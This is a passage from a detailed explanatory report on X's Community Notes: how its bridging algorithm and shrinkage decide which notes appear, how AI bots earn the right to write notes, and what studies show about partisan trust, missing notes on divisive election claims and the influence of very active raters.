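People who said they distrusted fact-checkers still changed their minds when fact-checkers labeled a post. But in a separate study of 1,000 people, Martel and Rand found that trust in fact-checkers predicted who would choose to see the labels. A platform that relied only on the first result might conclude that skeptics had come to accept its judges, when many skeptics would have turned the labels off if they could.

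Martel and Rand suggest several reasons for the gap between people's stated distrust of fact-checkers and their behavior, and these have different implications for legitimacy. Some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to show loyalty to their party, in which case surveys exaggerate the opposition. Others may recognize that a particular headline is false but remain skeptical of fact-checkers in general. Still others may trust fact-checkers' skill but distrust how they choose what to check. People in this last group could accept every label and still object to the institution, so more accurate labels would not change their minds.

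A chatbot on X partly avoids the complaint that fact-checkers target one side, because its users decide which posts it checks. But users in both parties ask it more about Republicans' posts, so a Republican could make the same complaint about the users.

AI may have an advantage with people who distrust the press, but the evidence is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), by Benjamin Horne, one of the researchers behind the two chatbots, compared labels from different sources. According to a summary by He and colleagues, labels from an unnamed AI lowered trust more than the others did among people with little trust in news organizations. But Horne also cites a 2020 study by Yaqub and co-authors in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from AI did. The result for an unnamed AI also may not hold for one whose owner people dislike.

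Which bot partisans choose is probably the best available sign of whom they accept as a judge, although choosing an adviser for yourself is a much smaller step than letting it decide what others see. Hall sees some merit in different models for different political views, because then "no company is seen as dictating values to everyone". He also asks whether it would be good for people to hear only what they already believe. The right-leaning bot in the 2026 experiments usually gave conservatives accurate verdicts, but its makers had told it to consult independent fact-checkers. A company competing for one party's loyalty would have less reason to do that. An AI that writes Community Notes, like the one Li and Bakker (2026) tested on X in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, can't succeed by pleasing one party, because the bridging algorithm wouldn't show notes that pleased only one side.

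## How does Community Notes choose which notes to show, and what does it publish?

X publishes the code of the bridging algorithm, along with the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check the results. AI writes a growing share of the notes. By June 2026, X's own AI writer was producing about half of the notes that ordinary users saw, and X doesn't appear to have published the Grok models that this writer uses.

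### From proposal to display

According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026), people can join Community Notes if their X account is at least six months old, has a verified phone number and hasn't recently broken the platform's rules. New members can only rate other people's notes. They can write their own once X considers their ratings reliable.

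Suppose a contributor proposes a note under the ballot post, saying that the voters died after mailing their ballots and linking to the county's statement. The note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. They rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. If its status changes to "Currently Rated Helpful", everyone sees it beneath the post. If it changes to "Currently Rated Not Helpful", even contributors have to take an extra step to read it.

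Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that X recalculates the scores every hour. X briefly holds back a successful note before displaying it, and can reverse the decision until two weeks after the contributor wrote the note. About 9% of notes reach ordinary users, on average 26 hours after the post.

The designers of Community Notes tried to keep notes from sounding like verdicts. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the designers, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall an early version in orange, headed "This is misleading information". The final version says "Readers added context they thought people might want to know." The team never calls notes fact-checks, and Keith Coleman, who leads the product, says they are meant to inform people, not tell them what to think. A Republican who resents being overruled about the ballots might therefore mind a note less than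 a label. But X still decides, through its algorithm, which notes appear.

### The bridging rule

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, in which a note passed if 84% of its ratings were favorable. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites research showing that contributors tended to approve notes from their own side and reject notes from the other. The side with more raters could therefore decide which notes passed. On 28 February 2022 Twitter, as X was then called, switched to a bridging algorithm and told contributors in a banner on the rating form that majority rule no longer applied.

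The decision to publish the data and code influenced the choice of algorithm. Jay Baxter, the engineer who led work on it, says that simply adding up votes is too easy to manipulate when both are public. His team built several alternatives, and the bridging algorithm did best in their tests.

The algorithm codes Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It then tries to predict every rating that contributors have given:

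predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to approve of notes. Positions are points on a line centered at zero, so positive and negative numbers are on opposite sides. The model infers positions from the ratings alone, without data on party affiliation, and places people who rate the same notes alike close together. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive, which raises the predicted rating. This product accounts for the approval that a note gets from its own side, and the note's helpfulness is what remains. X shows a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and rates it Not Helpful if its helpfulness is −0.08 or lower.

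Say that ten people rate the ballot note. Nine Democrats approve it and one Republican rejects it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the overall average is 0.5, that all ten are equally lenient (so that term is zero), and that the model has placed the Democrats at +1 and the Republican at −1. Also leave out *shrinkage*, an adjustment that lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. The note's helpfulness *h* and position *p* then have to satisfy two equations:

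- for the nine who approved, 0.5 + *h* + *p* = 1
- for the one who rejected, 0.5 + *h* − *p* = 0

Adding them gives 1 + 2*h* = 1, so *h* is 0 and *p* is 0.5. The model attributes all the approval to the note's position. The note would have passed with 90% approval under the old rule, but it stays hidden under the bridging rule.

| Who rated the note | Favorable ratings | Passes the old 84% rule? | Helpfulness | Passes the bridging rule? |
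|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine on one side approve, one on the other rejects | 9 of 10 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Five on one side approve; on the other, four approve and one rejects | 9 of 10 | Yes | 0.40 | Just |
| Five on each side approve | 10 of 10 | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |

The first two notes have the same tally but very different scores. In this simplified version, a note's helpfulness score is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the overall average. Ninety more approving Democrats would therefore not raise the first note's score, but a few more approving Republicans would.

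A correct note can stay hidden under this rule. If Republicans reject the note about the ballots because they don't believe the clerk, it never appears, however good the clerk's records are. The designers accept this. Coleman argues that displaying a correct note that people see as biased may reduce trust in the whole system. Baxter defends the rule by arguing that people who usually disagree tend to approve the same note only when it is accurate, such as one saying that a video of a bombing is two years old. A platform that wanted the most accurate set of labels might choose differently, but this rule at least directly seeks the approval of the people who lose.

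The live system adds more conditions. A note's position must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first note in the table would fail this test too. Its favorable ratings must also outnumber its unfavorable ones by enough, and the algorithm ignores raters who often go against the consensus. X has added other scorers to the main one, including one in November 2025 that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

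The new rule may also have changed how contributors behave. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Contributors' positions became less sharply split into two camps, and their approvals and rejections of each other's notes divided less neatly into opposing groups. But the share of hostile relationships between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. The researchers can't rule out that other changes at Twitter caused these shifts. Independent judges also rated 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

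### Why notes wait for ratings

Shrinkage pulls each note's helpfulness toward zero, and it pulls harder when there are fewer ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is like starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings that give no sign of whether it is helpful. The score is then

helpfulness = average surplus × *n* / (*n* + 9)

where *n* is the number of real ratings and the surplus is how far a rating exceeds what the model would expect that rater to give an unremarkable note.

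In the third row of the table, each of the ten ratings has a surplus of 0.5. Shrinkage lowers the note's score from 0.50 to 0.5 × 10/19, or 0.26, so the note isn't shown yet. It would need 36 such ratings to reach 0.40. The second note would never reach 0.40, because its average surplus is exactly 0.40 and shrinkage always lowers the score. On X itself, about ten ratings can be enough, but only if their average surplus is at least 0.76, which means the model must have predicted an average rating of about 0.24 or less from those raters.

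Under this formula, a favorable rating can move a note further from being shown. Each new rating raises the total surplus that the note needs by 0.40. If the model predicts that a generous contributor will give 0.7 and she chooses Helpful, she adds a surplus of only 0.3.

Shrinkage makes it harder for a few allies to push a note through in its first hour. It also leaves many well-liked notes unseen. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were still waiting but met every other condition he tested in the main scorer. About a third had an average surplus above 0.40 and lacked only enough ratings. Among the older notes in that group, 44% received no ratings from qualified contributors after their first day.

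"Needs More Ratings" therefore covers two different situations. Some notes have the support they need but too few ratings. Others, like the first one in the table, score near zero because the sides disagree, and more ratings in the same pattern would leave them there. A contributor who wonders why X never showed the ballot note can't tell from its status which of these happened.

### More than two sides

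The model puts all disagreement on a single line, which may not be enough. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 212.9 million public ratings and gave each rater and note a position on two lines instead of one. The first line matched the political left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. It was largely independent of the first and improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen.

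Two conservatives can disagree about whether to believe an official source. If both approve a note, they have bridged that disagreement, but a model with one line counts it only as agreement between two people on the same side. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. X had shown 71.5% of those closest to the middle of the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from it. They acknowledge that some of the hidden notes may have been less helpful, and they leave open whether X should have shown them. The ballot dispute probably involves both kinds of disagreement, since accepting the note means believing a county clerk. X says in its documentation that the model keeps to one line to avoid overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the data, and that it expects to add more lines as the data grow.

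### What X makes public

X says on its help page that it has made the algorithm and data public so that anyone can audit them. The scoring code is on GitHub, and X publishes the notes, ratings and contributor data every day. According to X's guide *Open-source code*, people who download the data and run the program will get scores and statuses that match those on the platform as of the data's date.

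Researchers have used both the code and the data. Nudo and colleagues ran X's own code with different groups of raters to see which notes would have appeared. Their data covered January 2021 to December 2025 and contained more than 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings from some 1.3 million people. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted their model in about three hours on one Nvidia T4 chip through Google's Colab service. Such work therefore needs little computing power, but it takes skills that most users lack.

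The public data don't identify who wrote each post, so nobody can count notes by party from these files alone to test the complaint that the system targets one party. Nudo and colleagues had to rely on a sample that other researchers had matched to Republican and Democratic accounts, and it covered only about a tenth of the ratings. X waits 48 hours before it releases the status of notes, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. The designers made contributors anonymous after early participants said they didn't want their names attached to a correction of the president.

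Being able to read the code doesn't give people a say in it. X develops the code internally and exports it to GitHub when it puts a new version into use. In 2024, X's repository page invited the public to suggest alternative scoring methods, but only ones separate from the core algorithm. Contributors write and rate the notes, but X alone sets the formula and the 0.40 threshold.

Experts can also read the same public code differently. Laprevotte's figure of nine imaginary ratings depends on how the program weighs its penalty against the number of ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos say they followed X's code too, but the method they describe implies that the penalty equals only about 0.15 of a rating. Laprevotte's figure fits better with the experience on X that notes need about ten ratings. Running the program would settle the question.

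Outsiders can also test a different rule on the same data. Laprevotte proposed showing a note if its ratings are at least as good, in eight respects, as those of five notes that X has already shown. Among 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X displayed. When X asked randomly chosen contributors for their opinion, 85.8% of their clear verdicts on the added notes were favorable, compared with 90.8% for the notes X had displayed. But in simulations, five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of pending notes shown with this rule, up from 4.0% under the main scorer alone.

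### How a bot earns the right to write

Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that letting bots write notes while people choose which to show can speed up corrections and still preserve the system's "trust and legitimacy". Several of them work on Community Notes at X.

X announced its AI writer program in July 2025 and admitted the first writer on 2 September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how the program works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They belong to the Community Notes team, now part of SpaceXAI, so this is the operator's own account. Anyone can apply with an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and doesn't already belong to a contributor. According to X's developer guide, a note can have up to 280 characters and must include a link to a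 source.

A new bot writes practice notes, and X runs three automatic checks on the latest 50:

- At least 95% must contain working links.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A model called ClaimOpinion scores how well each note addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. X compares these scores with those of notes that raters have found helpful. At least 30% of the bot's notes must score above the weakest fifth of those notes, and no more than 30% may score below all but the weakest twentieth.

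These checks keep out spam but leave raters to judge whether the note is true and whether the linked page supports it. Of the 65 accounts that had started the test by June 2026, 32 had submitted notes for rating. Only five failed on ClaimOpinion. The others either never wrote 50 practice notes or passed and then published nothing.

A bot's daily quota depends on its *hit rate*, the share of its notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A hit rate of 5% allows about 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes that received a verdict, the limit drops to two a day. Human writers, who have no such quota, average a hit rate of about 1.4%, which would allow a bot roughly five notes a day.

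Bots can write notes only on posts from lists that X gives them. These are posts on which users have asked for a note or shown doubt in some other way, for example by asking Grok whether a post is true. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day and the longest about 24,000, and a bot needs a good record to use the longer ones. Relying on users keeps the company from choosing the posts by hand, but any slant in what users question will carry over. Renault and colleagues found that people in both parties ask Grok about Republicans' posts more often than about Democrats' posts.

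When a note comes from a bot, contributors see purple text on its rating form and detail page that labels it as AI-generated. Miller and colleagues describe no such label in the box that ordinary users see beneath a post.

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which gives AI another role. When a contributor requests a note, Grok drafts it, and others then rate it and suggest changes, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. The system determines whether a revised version is a meaningful improvement.

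### The Community Writer

X's own bot, the *Community Writer*, is the most productive. From 2 to 29 June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes shown, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. In an outside count, Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. DiResta (2026) says in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six dominant ones.

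The Community Writer has to pass the same entry test, keep to the same quotas and take its posts from the same lists as other bots. One model predicts which posts could get a successful note. Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version with extra training on what contributors found helpful in the past, then research each of these posts and write up to three drafts apiece, unless they conclude that the post needs no correction. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version, and other models check whether it should be rejected. One predicts how raters would respond, one compares the draft with recent failures, and one checks screenshots of the post against the sources.

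The table follows the posts on the longest list through these stages.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the longest list in the four weeks | 682,889 |
| The first model thinks a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| Grok drafts a note | 76,787 |
| The bot submits a note to raters | 8,981 |
| Raters approve a note for display | 946 |

Human raters make the final decision, since the system doesn't let a bot rate a note or display one by itself. In the table's final step, raters rejected or left undecided about nine-tenths of the posts' notes. But the models had already discarded nearly nine-tenths of the drafts before any contributor saw them. The bot also withdraws notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three, so later raters can't reverse the outcome. In the terms Thibaut and Walker used for courts, human contributors keep decision control, under a formula that X wrote. They now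 share process control, which is the choice of what evidence to put forward, with a program.

AI has increased the number of corrections people see. The daily number of notes shown, counting those written by people and by bots, was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before the first bot arrived. Among posts that received a helpful note in June, 42% had only AI proposals and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues think this is because people saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. People might also be less inclined to write when a bot has already proposed a note. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts that it and another writer both covered.

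SpaceXAI has released the Community Writer under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and change it. The release includes the full prompts for both writers and for the models that reject drafts, as well as the training code for the models that choose posts and withdraw notes. The training code for ClaimOpinion is public too. Miller and colleagues don't say that the company has published the weights of Grok 4.20, CN Grok or the customized Grok that predicts raters' reactions, or the data and code for their special training, so Grok itself is apparently closed.

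An outsider can read the company's instructions to CN Grok but can't download the model and test it for partisan bias. The public data includes the bot's finished notes and their ratings, along with everyone else's. Researchers can see which posts the bot corrected and how the two sides responded, but not the drafts it discarded.

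## Do opposing sides accept the notes that Community Notes shows?

Republicans and Democrats both find the notes that X shows fairly trustworthy, and contributors on both sides rate AI-written notes at least as highly as human-written ones. But X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree approve of it, so the notes that one side would resent mostly stay hidden. Readers often see no correction on the most divisive claims, such as stories about stolen elections.

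### Trust in the note

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, compared notes with plain warning flags. In the spring of 2023 they recruited 1,810 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with a balance of Biden and Trump supporters. Everyone judged the same 36 real posts from X, half of them misleading. One group saw only the posts. A second group also saw a flag on each misleading post saying that expert fact-checkers considered it misleading. A third group saw the same flag, credited to community fact-checkers. The fourth instead saw the note from X, which explained what was wrong with the post.

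Participants then rated how trustworthy each fact-check was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Expert flags averaged 0.59, community flags 0.57 and notes 0.63. Attributing a flag to the community instead of experts therefore lowered trust slightly, while the explanation in the notes raised it. In a follow-up experiment with 675 people, adding a community flag to the note did not change trust on average. By combining the two experiments, the researchers estimated that an explanation raised trust in a community flag by 6.7 percentage points among Trump supporters and 3.5 among Biden supporters.

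All three groups that saw fact-checks read a general description of where the fact-checks came from. The researchers did not vary what participants knew about X's code or data, so the result can't show whether publishing the algorithm adds anything. It is evidence for explainability, like the German letters that gave applicants a reason for a refusal.

The partisan gap also remained with notes. Biden supporters gave them 0.68 and Trump supporters 0.58, compared with 0.64 and 0.56 across all three kinds of fact-check. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when a participant saw a note instead of an expert flag.

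| Participants | The misleading post favored | Trust in the fact-check | How misleading they judged the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden supporters | Their own side | +6.4 | +2.4 |
| Biden supporters | Neither side | +7.4 | +4.5 |
| Biden supporters | The other side | +4.5 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Trump supporters | Their own side | +2.3 | +4.5 |
| Trump supporters | Neither side | +4.2 | +4.4 |
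| Trump supporters | The other side | +4.0 | −1.2 (not significant) |

The note raised trust least among Trump supporters who, like the Republican neighbor, read a misleading post that favored their own side. Yet it changed their opinion of the post as much as it did for any group, so a note can evidently persuade people without gaining much of their trust. Among participants who said they seldom rely on fact-checks, replacing the flag with a note did not significantly raise trust.

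Drolsbach and colleagues did not ask whether X should show notes at all. They also used only notes that had passed the bridging algorithm, so participants never saw a note that contributors on their own side had voted down.

### Notes written by an AI

Those notes were written before X allowed bots to write them. Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and studied how contributors rated its notes. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence and was told to cover outlets on the left, center and right. GPT-5-mini then decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The bot published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

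Contributors rated AI-written notes higher on average, even though they could see which notes came from an AI. Li and Bakker grouped contributors as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning, using the position X's algorithm infers from their past ratings. The last column of the table gives the AI's advantage on a scale from 0 (Not Helpful) to 1 (Helpful), in a model that accounts for generous raters and popular notes.

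| Raters | AI notes: average share of Helpful ratings | Human notes: average share of Helpful ratings | AI's advantage in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

Among right-leaning raters, the advantage nearly disappears in the model. The raw shares show a larger advantage, probably because they count every note equally, including those with very few ratings.

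A second version of the model uses each rater's exact position *f*, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

AI's advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

The model predicts that a rater at the center prefers the AI notes to the human notes by 0.104. The predicted gap is still 0.100 for a rater at −0.5, on the left, but only 0.013 for a rater at +0.5, on the right. The model predicts that raters prefer the human notes beyond about +0.55 on the right and about −1 on the left.

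The pattern stayed almost the same after Li and Bakker accounted for the notes' length, readability, tone and number of links. The choice of sources may matter more. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, and posts on X in 4.2%, compared with 18.7% for people. Conservatives who distrust mainstream news might rate an AI note lower because of its link, but Li and Bakker did not test whether the two sides reacted differently to particular sources.

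Contributors can also tick reasons for a rating. In unfavorable ratings, they were less likely to call the AI's notes argumentative or biased (15.4%, against 22.3% for human notes) and more likely to say that the post needed no note (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI sometimes took a joke or an opinion too literally. Saying that a post needed no note is an objection to intervening at all, so it comes closer to challenging the AI's right to judge than a complaint about a bad link does.

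Still, a Helpful rating mostly measures whether raters agree with the outcome. A conservative who approves a note may be approving a correction to a Democrat's post, and Li and Bakker did not separate ratings by whose side the note corrected. Their results show that an AI can write notes that both sides like, but not how either side reacts when the AI corrects its posts.

### How timing distorts the comparison

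Although the AI's notes got better ratings, X showed 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Bots start later because X lets them write only about posts that enough users have already questioned, while people can write as soon as they see a post. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes get more exposure, so the median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

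X's scoring makes it harder for notes with few ratings to be shown. Suppose raters liked two notes equally, with each note's ratings averaging 0.5 above what the algorithm predicted. By Laprevotte's formula, the note with 51 ratings would score 0.43, above the 0.40 that X requires, while the note with 22 ratings would score below 0.40. X would show the first note but not yet the second.

Li and Bakker tried to address this in three ways. They left out notes with few ratings, compared notes written within an hour of each other, and rescored notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on the same post.

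| Comparison | AI notes reaching display | Human notes reaching display |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The numbers in the last row are low because the method discards most ratings. In that comparison, the AI's notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 against 0.18.

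When the timing is fair, AI notes reach readers about as often as human ones. In 21,978 cases, one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two notes got the same rating in 71% of these cases, while the rater preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. Most raters evidently don't care enough about who wrote a note to change their rating.

### Did the rule make raters less partisan?

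Agreement across party lines would mean more if contributors had become fairer judges of the other side's notes. Bertani and colleagues looked for such a change around February 2022, when X replaced majority rule with the bridging algorithm. They found that contributors' inferred positions became less sharply split, and they also measured how neatly approvals and rejections divided people into two camps.

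They drew the camps to minimize exceptions, meaning hostile relationships within a camp and friendly ones between camps, and counted the exceptions that remained. Then they shuffled the friendly and hostile relationships at random and counted again. The real network had 74% fewer exceptions than the shuffled ones before the switch and 65% fewer afterwards, so the camps were still there but less clearly divided.

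New contributors can't fully explain this, because the inferred positions also became less split among people who rated notes in both periods. Those people also became slightly stricter. The split weakened gradually from month to month, as one would expect if contributors were adapting to the new rule.

Contributors may have been adapting to an incentive. New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus. Bertani and colleagues suspect that this is why hostile ratings rose, since finding an obvious flaw in a note takes less work than confirming that its sources support it. The same incentive could make people look less partisan without changing their opinions, because a Republican who wants to write notes has a reason to predict what both sides will accept and rate accordingly. The study also had no comparison group. It ended in September 2022,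 so it can't show how today's much larger pool of contributors behaves.

### No note on the most divisive claims

X shows fewer notes because it requires agreement between opposing sides. Bertani and colleagues found that the bridging algorithm reached a verdict on a smaller share of notes than majority rule had, which they describe as trading coverage for broader agreement. They also cite a 2026 study by Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti, which found that more polarizing posts are less likely to get a note that both sides accept.

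NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, searched X for false claims about the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found notes on only 13 of the posts, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The other 93.1% had none, which implies a sample of about 190 posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of his posts carried a note. The 93.1% is a share of sampled posts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), so one popular rumor could account for many of them.

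The percentage alone doesn't show that partisan disagreement was the cause. A post can lack a note because nobody wrote one, because too few people rated the note or because the two sides disagreed. Bertani and colleagues found that only about 13% of posts that attract notes ever display one. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, in which 209 of 283 misleading election posts, or 74%, displayed no accurate note. The two groups chose their posts separately, so the figures can't show whether coverage has become worse.

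A rumor from June 2026 shows the effect of disagreement on its own. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces a claim that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Across both updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals did. The Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles examined the county's records and called the claim false.

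DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked it, including 13 written by bots. X showed none. The notes had plenty of ratings, but nearly all failed for lack of consensus, according to an analysis by the research dashboard NoteTracker. DiResta concludes that "party-line disagreement can become a veto on a basic factcheck".

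The veto also stopped bad notes. Eight of the 60 argued that the rumor was true, and X's Collaborative Notes tool at first drafted one confirming the screenshot, because the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed. None of these notes appeared either. A platform that let its AI publish directly might have spread the rumor on the first night, although the tool later corrected itself.

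The same would probably happen to the ballot post. In her later account of building an AI note writer, DiResta lists dead voters among the rumors that return at every election. She adds that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so a bot may be unable to read the county's statement until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it. She believes that requiring consensus makes the system seem more legitimate, but she has not measured this.

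If she is right, some of that legitimacy comes from never overruling a united side. A Republican who believes the rumor sees no verdict he could resent, so nobody learns whether he would accept one. People who know the rumor is false lose out, and they see a platform doing nothing. The studies of trust in notes did not measure what these people think of X.

A missing note may also mislead readers who have no opinion yet. In the survey experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, accurate posts without a fact-check seemed 3.2 points less misleading to people who saw notes on other posts. The effect was 5.2 points for expert flags. If a missing note reassures people about false posts too, notes on other posts make a rumor slightly more believable when raters can't agree on a note for it. The experiment couldn't test this, because every misleading post in it had a fact-check.

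### Publishing by precedent

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed showing notes whose ratings match those of notes that X has already shown, which would fill some of the gaps. His rule compares support and opposition separately for each side of the political divide, and a note qualifies only if it would still pass after one more rater opposed it as strongly as possible.

The rule would mainly add notes that both sides already like but too few people have rated. Among the notes it would add, the median share of Not Helpful ratings was 6.4%, about the same as for the notes that X showed. X had also shown 22,596 notes that the rule would have excluded, and these were more contested, with a median of 15.0%. Strong opposition from one side still blocks a note under the rule, so the corrections about Pratt's votes would almost certainly have failed again.

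About a third of the notes that the rule added before the two-week deadline would no longer have qualified once all the ratings were in. If X waited for the deadline, the rule would add 22,351 notes, and randomly chosen contributors rated those as favorably as the ones X displayed. But by then most people would have stopped reading the posts.

To correct posts claiming an election was stolen, X would have to show notes that one side rejects. This happened under majority rule whenever one side had more raters, and it also happens on platforms that rely on professional fact-checkers or a classifier. Showing such notes would give researchers the disliked verdicts they need to test perceived legitimacy, but it would also cause the resentment that Community Notes was meant to avoid.

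### Whom the raters represent

The bridging algorithm finds agreement among contributors, who volunteer to rate other people's corrections without pay. Li and Bakker call them self-selected. DiResta points out that a note's raters come from the people who saw the post, so the mix depends partly on whom X's feed showed it to. Laprevotte adds that these people probably already had opinions on the subject. He therefore judged notes by the ratings X collects when it shows notes to contributors at random. That removes the bias in who sees a note, but everyone in the random sample has still chosen to join Community Notes.

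The scoring algorithm's filters narrow the group further. In the data that Bertani and colleagues used, 12,813 people rated notes in the seven months after the 2022 switch, and the filters left 2,171 of them, about one in six. The filters drop people with fewer than ten ratings, which is reasonable, and people whose ratings often go against the consensus. Some people in the second group are careless or malicious, but others may distrust the sources that most contributors accept, and their acceptance is the hardest to win.

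Experienced contributors also dominate the process of improving notes that Grok drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 19,146 versions of these notes produced by early May 2026. Suggestions about facts and context were more likely to change a draft than judgments about policy. X showed these joint notes less often than notes that a person or a bot had written alone, largely because too few people rated them.

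Americans may not think a platform's users represent them well. In the survey by Martel and colleagues, respondents rated a jury of a platform's users as less legitimate than a nationally representative or politically balanced one. Community Notes tries to achieve political balance through its formula, but it doesn't recruit equal numbers from each side.

The survey by Drolsbach and colleagues gives a rough check on how far contributors' approval carries over to other people. Contributors with opposing views had approved every note in it, yet Trump supporters trusted the notes 10 points less than Biden supporters did. The gap on X may be different, because the participants were reading an experimental survey and came from Prolific, where educated people are probably overrepresented. X could measure the gap there by asking randomly chosen users, including those whose side a note corrects,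 the question it now asks randomly chosen contributors.

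## Why is Community Notes still disputed when its code and data are public?

Community Notes is one of the few large moderation systems that outsiders can rerun, yet people still accuse it of serving a small faction or its owner. The published files show things like how many ratings an account gave. Most of the disputes are about who runs an account or whether raters worked together, which the files rarely show, and whether X ought to be writing notes at all, which they can't show. Critics also get much of their evidence from the public code and data.

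### The busiest raters

The bridging algorithm requires agreement between opposing sides, but it can't make everyone take part equally. Nudo and colleagues found that by December 2025, about 20% of contributors had given about 80% of the ratings. Active raters also kept returning to posts by the same people. The pattern implies that a very active rater would eventually cover posts by about 430 authors, compared with 970 if they had chosen posts at random.

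The busiest raters were also more partisan. Nudo and colleagues estimated each person's leaning from how they rated notes on Republicans' and Democrats' posts. Contributors as a whole leaned very slightly Democratic, but the most active tenth leaned Republican overall and split into two sharply opposed camps. People in either party who suspect the other side runs the system can therefore find support in the same data. However, if one party's accounts post more false claims, this measure will make a fair-minded rater who approves accurate corrections look like a partisan of the other party.

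Nudo and colleagues tested how much the most active raters matter by running X's published code without the top ten. Of the 152,565 notes on display, 4,587 (3%) no longer qualified, and 7,768 other notes lost their Not Helpful status. Removing 10,000 raters, fewer than 1% of the total, had a much larger effect. Of the notes rated Not Helpful in either the original run or this one, only 69% had that status in both. The researchers conclude that authority ends up "in the hands of a small, highly active subset of users".

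Their simulation does not show that these people tilted the results toward their own side. A note needs about ten ratings before X can show it, so removing as many ratings as the simulation did, from any contributors, would keep some notes from being shown. The researchers didn't test removing the same number of ratings from ordinary contributors. They also let the program rescore notes more than two weeks old, which X normally locks.

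Nudo and colleagues suggest capping each person's activity or giving less weight to the busiest raters. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check that X already uses, which recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the score falls too low, the note has to wait for more ratings. This makes it harder for a few busy people to push a note onto the site, but it doesn't help a note that the same people have voted down.

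### Raters who work together

People on both left and right have accused their opponents of organizing to hide notes. In October 2024, the conservative outlet The Federalist (2024) reported on volunteers for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. According to a user of the campaign's Discord server, one goal was to get volunteers onto X to block notes they disliked. This is evidence of intent, whether or not any notes were hidden as a result.

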